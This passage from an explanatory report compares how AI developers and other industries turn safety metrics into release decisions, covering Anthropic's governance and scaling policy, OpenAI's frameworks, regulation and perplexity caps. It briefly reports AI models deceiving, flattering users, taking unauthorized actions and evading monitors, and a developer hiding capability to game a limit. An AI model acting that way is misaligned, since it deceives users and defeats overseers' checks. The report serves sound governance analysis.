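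They could do so without formally breaking many rules. OpenAI has not said what scores GPT-6.1 needed, so outsiders would not notice if the pass mark fell. The company also writes its own framework and can revise it. According to Georgetown's brief, ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks the framework required it to assess before release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, this time to cover training and safeguards more broadly. Publishing the pass marks in advance would let outsiders see if OpenAI later lowered them, but it would also make the tests easier to train for.

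Competition makes restraint harder for a single company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said its existing safeguards prevented the sort of behavior that might warrant a pause like OpenAI's, and that neither company was stopping. When only one developer holds back a model, it bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. This is one reason OpenAI has since proposed limits that all the leading developers would share.

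Jackson concludes that governments, not companies, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A regulator wouldn't lose sales by blocking a release, and a company couldn't waive the regulator's decision. But a regulator can also give way, as the NRC did when it let Davis-Besse keep running. An AI regulator would need staff who could interpret the tests and its own access to the models, and for now the companies have most of both.

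## Ownership and release rules at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to settle in advance who would resolve conflicts between safety and revenue. A trust elects most of its directors, and since 2023 a written policy has governed how it trains and releases dangerous models. Both arrangements faced new pressure in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

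### The corporation, the trust and the founders

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him with the platform. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. Anthropic's directors can similarly turn down profit for the sake of safety, but the company's legal status doesn't require it, and they have wide leeway to decide what benefits humanity.

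The *Long-Term Benefit Trust* has more definite power. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust holds a single share that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. One of the five trustee seats is empty, and the current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

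The trustees don't approve ordinary releases. If they thought management was ignoring a bad test result, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The company could easily release the model before that happened. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic warns public shareholders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors therefore can't force faster or slower releases. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in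 the company that holds it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, as co-founders, so the managers whom the Trust is supposed to check belong to the group that may be able to overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

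| Arrangement | What it could do about a profitable but unsafe release | What could defeat it | Known use for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Let directors give up profit | The directors' own view of what benefits humanity | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace a majority of the directors | Founders and employees acting together | None |
| Founders' share | Protect managers who delay the release from impatient shareholders | Disagreement among the founders, or their departure | None |

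All three powers exist formally, but there is no public case of anyone using them to stop or change a release. Managers may avoid decisions that the trustees would oppose, which outsiders would not see. Anthropic has had no publicly known dispute between the trustees and management, so nobody can say who would win one.

Control of the votes also doesn't remove commercial pressure. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price, so a 1% fall in the price costs each of them about $200 million. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce that loss to $40 million. The company's own obligations may matter more. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic would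 have to keep growing quickly to pay for them even if the founders owned no shares.

### What test results required from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. The table shows how its main versions treated a worrying test result.

| Version | What the result required | Who judged it | Commitment to pause |
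|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The safeguards listed for the next "AI Safety Level" | Anthropic, using tests specified beforehand | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stronger safeguards, unless Anthropic could argue that the model was well short of the threshold | Anthropic, with input from internal critics and outside experts | Kept |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A report weighing the risks against the benefits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and the Trust | Replaced by delays that depend on competitors |
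| 3.4, July 2026 (in force) | The same, with a revised threshold for automated AI research | The same | The same, though Anthropic may still choose to pause |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to making adequate safeguards a condition for training more powerful models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards can't keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

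After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Tests in one area were not designed to leave the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, and the new policy dropped that number. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and argued, plausibly, that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It deserves some credit for reporting failures that outsiders would not have noticed. Still, relaxing a rule after breaking it improves a company's compliance record the next year even if the company is no more careful.

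The clearest case of a test result changing a product came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, the first time it had used them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. The protections include software that screens conversations, restrictions on who can bypass the screening, and rewards for people who find ways around it. Anthropic still sold the model, but the screening uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests, so the result probably cost it some money.

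Eight days before that release, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 dropped the requirement for all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the safeguards than from an employee who stole it. That argument is reasonable for this particular risk, but Anthropic had left the stricter standard in place when it revised the policy only six weeks earlier, so the timing suggests that the approaching deadline contributed to the change.

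### Giving up the unconditional pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its stronger models, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

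Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

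The disagreement is over how much a pause by Anthropic would increase the risk from its rivals. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival's models add 3. If Anthropic pauses and the rival carries on as before, the total falls from 4 points to 3. If the pause gives the rival less reason to be careful and its contribution rises to 5, the total rises to 5. The pause therefore does harm only if it increases the rival's risk by more than 1 point. Nobody can measure that increase, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe it would be large.

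Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as conditional, and argued that if it had been, the policy could have said so.

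Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable itself. He would still rather it broke its commitments openly than quietly, especially just before a release. The old promise had some force even though Anthropic could revise it, because the company would have had to change the policy publicly and defend the change to release a model that violated it. Under the new policy, it can make the same release by writing a favorable report.

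### When the current policy requires a delay

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must wait until its own are at least as good.

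Anthropic's commitment to delay does not cover a close race against a careless competitor. A delay loses the most customers in a close race, so the commitment does not apply when commercial pressure is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this leaves the decision to the people in charge at the time.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approve a *Risk Report* every three to six months and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has considerable influence over whether this condition applies.

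In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This could matter because the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. There is no public case of the Trust requesting such a review or refusing to approve a report. Without a request, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

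The reports leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a severe hidden tendency to pursue harmful goals is "very unlikely" in its models, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, and the policy sets no maximum acceptable risk that would decide between them. The *Risk Report* is much like the discretionary scorecard at Global Financial Services, except that Anthropic publishes its reasoning.

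Anthropic also publishes goals for its safety work in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and grades its own progress on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company compared the system with the results of public contests held between April and September. Public deadlines help safety staff compete for money and computing power, but the policy calls the goals "not hard commitments", and missing one doesn't delay a release.

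### A threshold that is also a business goal

The policy's threshold for automated AI research covers either a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make models the equivalent of 9 times larger in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years of that progress in one, making models the equivalent of 81 times larger (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI's help.

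In November the company decided that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to its stock market filing, dated November 10, that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. The day before, the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because the safety documentation covers a single model while the amendment covers the direction of the company's research.

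Anthropic must get an outside review of its reports on models that have crossed the threshold. It thinks Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, so the announcement probably does not require a review yet. The duty to delay can apply earlier, when such a model is imminent, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful.

Meeting the threshold is also a business goal for Anthropic. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as having its AI speed up the creation of better AI, and the filing warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. The result that calls for more caution is therefore also evidence to investors that the strategy is working, whereas most organizations in earlier sections would have welcomed a better safety result if it had required no sacrifice. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)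 reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can improve itself.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more that it wanted to use to improve security.

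This is the best evidence that safety concerns can change Anthropic's schedule, and the company took this first step alone. The month before, Mowshowitz had understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and he thought it was downplaying its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

The evidence that a bad test result caused the delay is weaker. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic named no poor test result and cited a general need for safeguards to catch up. The threshold decision three weeks earlier may well have contributed. But the policy doesn't require a six-week delay when Anthropic meets the threshold, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. Management therefore appears to have chosen the delay voluntarily, and there is no sign that the Trust or the founders' share played any part.

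The cost of the pause is also hard to judge. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $800 million at the third quarter's rate. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price, so even a 1% rise would add $14 billion. Investors evidently didn't expect the pause to do much damage. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5.2, so its customers already had a new model. The share sale had also been due to close ten days before the announcement.

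A pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop Anthropic's own researchers from using a new model. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and most of that risk arises inside the company before any customer gets access. The training delay reduces the risk more because it postpones the next model for everyone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of progress. Anthropic's own rules may change sooner. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company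 intends to have a policy on the pace of its research by mid-January, about when the postponed training is due to begin.

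## Which arrangements gave safety metrics force, and which of them AI developers have

Anthropic's own staff test its models, and its chief executive helps judge the results. The inspectors who rate nuclear plants answer to an organization that no single plant owner controls. The table compares the nine cases on points like these, and its last column lists what happened when acting on the safety figure would have cost money.

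| Case | Who produced the figure | Whom they answered to | How the organization used it | Who checked it | Under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Financial Services | Auditors and supervisors | The bank's management | Weight, mostly at supervisors' discretion | No known outsider | The bank based bonuses on revenue alone |
| Wells Fargo | Company investigators | Managers outside the sales division | Information | Internal auditors | Sales goals stayed until the scandal |
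| Mid Staffordshire | University researchers | Nobody at the hospital | Information | Inspectors, after the trust won its new status | The trust cut nurses and later hired coders |
| American hospitals | Employers, states and Medicare | Nobody at the hospitals | Information, then a weight with a cap | Outside researchers, afterwards | Many hospitals improved, but some surgeons avoided sick patients |
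| Executive pay | Company managers | The chief executive | Weight | The board's pay committee | Boeing cut the weight on safety after a year |
| Nuclear plants | INPO's inspectors | A board made up mostly of utility chiefs | Information, and a weight in insurance premiums | The NRC, through its own inspections | Peach Bottom ran for 15 months after the lowest rating |
| Meta | Safety staff | Executives with revenue targets | Information, inside a revenue guardrail | Nobody outside, until leaks and lawsuits | Meta disbanded a team that had halved banned ads from China |
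| OpenAI | Safety staff and testers | Company leaders | Gate, with a possible override | Outside assessors, since late 2026 | It released a flattering model in 2025 and shelved a deceptive one in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Its own staff | The chief executive and a policy officer | Once close to a gate, now mostly information | Outside reviewers, in some cases | It dropped its unconditional pause, then chose to delay a model |

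Most of these cases left a public record because something went wrong, so the sample is biased and probably omits arrangements that quietly worked. The evidence is also uneven, since Wisconsin had comparison groups, while the evidence on OpenAI's gate comes from a few decisions within a few months. The ranking below is therefore a judgement, and the cases in the middle could easily be ordered differently.

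### Penalties from outsiders, and gates

Metrics had the most force when an outsider could penalize a company for a bad reading. The Federal Reserve's asset cap meant that Wells Fargo had to fix its controls before it could grow, and Taiwan's threat of fines led Meta to verify advertisers that it left unverified elsewhere. But a penalty works only if it exceeds what the unsafe business earns and the regulator is willing to impose it. At Davis-Besse, for example, the NRC shelved its order and let the reactor run. Companies can also fix only what the regulator checks, as Meta did when it cleaned up the searches that Japanese officials were using. The effect of insurers is harder to judge, because the only case is nuclear power, where the ratings behind the premiums are secret.

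Gates come next, provided that a named person has to decide. The most encouraging example is OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety explained publicly. Anthropic, however, eased a security standard eight days before releasing a model that had to meet it. A company can defeat a gate by training a model to pass a particular test, but the easiest way is to move the threshold, so an outsider who hears that a model passed should ask when the company last changed the threshold. It also matters where the threshold is set. Medicare's safety cap was a strict gate on paper, but it lowered very few hospitals' ratings.

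### Publication, outside checks and the board

Publishing safety metrics worked well in Wisconsin's maternity wards but badly in New York's heart surgery, where surgeons could choose their patients. AI developers have some similar freedom, because they can often choose which test results to publish.

Assurance makes a safety figure more trustworthy but doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. The inspectorate's advisers at Mid Staffordshire found unsatisfactory care that the hospital's own reviewers had missed. But INPO raised Peach Bottom's rating less than six months before the plant's shutdown. A company can weaken an outside check by controlling when the assessors come and what they may see.

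Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, but few banks had this arrangement, and the boards that chose it may already have been more cautious. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could also go to the board, but this access achieved little because he thought the figures were tolerable. Managers can undermine the arrangement more directly by editing what the board reads, as they did with Wells Fargo's count of dismissals.

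Tying pay to safety metrics has the weakest evidence. Companies with formula-based emissions targets did emit less, but Transocean's executives earned a safety bonus for a year in which nine of its employees died. Boards can set easy targets or judge hard ones generously, and even a demanding, fairly judged safety target usually determines only a tiny part of an executive's total pay. Safety-linked pay may still be useful for employees further down an organization, who have less stock and more control over daily work.

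### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of their release decisions. For the other developers, a useful source is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows each company's grade for governance and accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblowing, and a weakness identified in the index.

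| Developer | Governance grade | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Weakened its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement |
| Meta | D+ | No mechanism for auditing its safety framework, and suppression of dissent |
| xAI | F | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to a release decision |

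By this account, xAI's thresholds look like gates but only provide information. Google DeepMind may well have a working gate, but unless outsiders know who operates it, they can't tell whether the person who can stop a release also has a revenue target. The index recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonably good, according to the panel, but the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This is a serious fault, since Meta's scam figures became public through leaked documents.

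The grades need some caution. The experts used their own weights, much as the supervisors at Global Financial Services did. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more open, but a company can also score badly because it discloses little. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement about superintelligence, which measures its opinions more than its practices. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company's C grade may be out of date.

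The index is an attempt to improve safety through publication, and so far it hasn't had an obvious effect. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in December 2025, one received a higher overall grade, four received lower grades and three stayed the same. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Wisconsin's hospitals had to face local doctors, donors and newspaper readers, whereas an AI company's customers may never see its grade, or may care more about how well its model writes code.

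### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

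The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own procedures, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around its overseers. Developers must review the framework every year. If they make a "material modification" (the act does not define "material"), they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

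The 30 days allow the kind of change Anthropic made before releasing Claude Opus 4. A company could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Large developers must at least disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but they can redact documents to protect trade secrets or security.

Whistleblower protection is one of the act's more forceful parts. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask a court to order the company to stop, and recover their lawyers' fees if they win. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the company carries the burden of proof once an employee has made an initial case. Night-shift engineers, not inspectors, exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, so this protection could matter a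 good deal.

The penalties are small, at up to $1 million according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The act does make it a violation for a large developer to disregard its own framework, so a published promise has some legal force, but the developer decides how strict the promise is. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

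The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories assign responsibility for managing the most serious risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns with regulators. They also write a report on each covered model and update it if the reasons for thinking the model safe no longer hold.

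According to the Future of Life Institute, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, using an export-control directive that cited national security. This power is much stronger than California's, but a developer can't prepare for it by meeting a published safety standard.

### How OpenAI responded, and the case for internal audit

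OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's act and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Under the new document, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. Test scores set in advance indicate when a model may have reached a more dangerous tier, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is the right way to handle a doubtful result. The company "may" consult outside experts but is not required to.

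Several harms from the earlier cases would fit this framework poorly. OpenAI's definition of serious risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A flattering chatbot may slightly harm a great many people without causing such an incident. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and unauthorized actions, which belong to the category it calls loss of control. Its tiers for that category are still exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI therefore seems to have gone beyond what its legal framework clearly required when it stopped the model.

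Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo handles compliance in California, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee risk for EU purposes. It's hard to see how a subsidiary's directors would stop a launch that the parent company badly wanted. OpenAI's legal staff run the process for changing the framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require the committee to approve them. It also has no section on whistleblowers.

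Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues that AI developers need an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. Such a team could tell the board if the safety staff were running the wrong tests, and employees could bring it their concerns. He acknowledges that internal auditors may miss the problem, or may come to serve management's interests.

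Wells Fargo's internal auditors approved a process without asking whether the number it produced was alarming. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake by confirming that staff ran every required test while ignoring a failed one. They would be more useful if the board asked them each quarter to list the releases that went ahead despite a failed test and the thresholds the company had changed.

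### Limits that rivals would share

These arrangements don't help much if a careful company loses its customers to a less careful rival. Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer $1 billion if it waits alone, because customers leave, but $200 million if its rival waits too. A developer that values the extra safety at $500 million would accept a joint delay but refuse to wait alone. It would also worry that its rival might agree to the delay and then keep working.

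In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) sets this beside US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies' own calls for a pause all depend on companies in several countries stopping at once, and no company has offered to stop first.

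On November 30, in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as a starting point for common safety standards. A developer could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

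INPO had an easier start, because few nuclear utilities competed for customers in its early years. AI developers might suffer from a rival's accident if it led to strict regulation, but they could also gain the rival's customers. That possible gain makes them less reliable partners in a joint slowdown.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's intelligence by its *perplexity*, which indicates how well it predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

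perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They often report its logarithm, called the *loss*, which carries the same information.

One advantage of the measure is that it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another is that Pachocki had already published OpenAI's figures, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, as Mowshowitz (2026) records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

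Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit because it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), gives his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

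Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. The multitask model also predicts a shift to reinforcement learning, because restricting pretraining, which outsiders can measure, makes the unmeasured activity more attractive.

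Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies under a cap would put far more effort into improving models by other methods.

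Developers could also make perplexity look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. That trick would be obvious, but a milder version could be harder to spot. If a developer made a model with a perplexity of 8 rate 1% of correct words a billion times less likely, its average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(1,000,000,000), or about 0.21, and its perplexity would rise to about 9.8. The model could then appear to be within a limit that it has in fact passed.

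Larsen and colleagues want outside auditors to read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company had hidden. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the companies could improve a flawed standard later. They are more worried that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause and then catch up very quickly when it ended.

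Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's capability once all its training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would close some of the gaps, but they would also give companies more thresholds to negotiate, and someone would have to check each new measure.

### A failed safety test under three rules

A hypothetical launch shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer would earn $600 million more by releasing a model now than by waiting six weeks to fix a fault. The model has passed nine of its ten safety tests but failed the one that measures whether it stays within what users have authorized. Releasing it now carries a 10% chance of a serious accident, a risk the fix would remove. The accident would cost the company $2 billion and other people $8 billion.

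The expected loss is therefore $200 million for the company and $800 million for everyone else. Waiting is better overall, because the total expected loss of $1 billion exceeds the $600 million gain. But the company would expect to gain a net $400 million by launching.

Suppose a launch score gives the commercial case a weight of 60% and safety a weight of 40%, and a model needs 75 points out of 100. The commercial case scores 90. The model scores 90 on nine safety tests and 40 on a tenth, which it fails, so its safety average is 85 and its total is 88. If it scored zero on the failed test, its total would still be above 86.

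| Rule | What settles the decision | Result | If competition raises the gain to $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | A combined score of 88 | Launch | Launch |
| Gate with an override | The chief executive compares $600 million with $200 million | Launch, with a signed override | A stronger reason to override |
| Gate checked from outside | An assessor repeats the test, and nobody at the company can waive it | Wait until the model passes | A stronger reason to fix the fault quickly |

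The override does some good because somebody has to sign it and a court could later read it. Publishing it would change the decision if the lost trust cost the company more than $400 million. Gates of this kind tend to hold when waiting costs the company little. If the launch were worth only $150 million, for example, the chief executive would prefer to wait even if the override were not going to be published.

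With the outside check, each week of delay costs the company $100 million. It would pay up to $200 million to finish the repair in four weeks instead of six, so commercial pressure now speeds up the safety work. The outside assessors at OpenAI don't have the power to impose such a delay.

The outside check is also expensive when the test wrongly finds a safe model unsafe. A repeat test that takes a week costs $100 million, and six weeks of unnecessary repairs cost $600 million. A developer could reasonably ask for a fast repeat test and agreement on the method before anyone knows the result.
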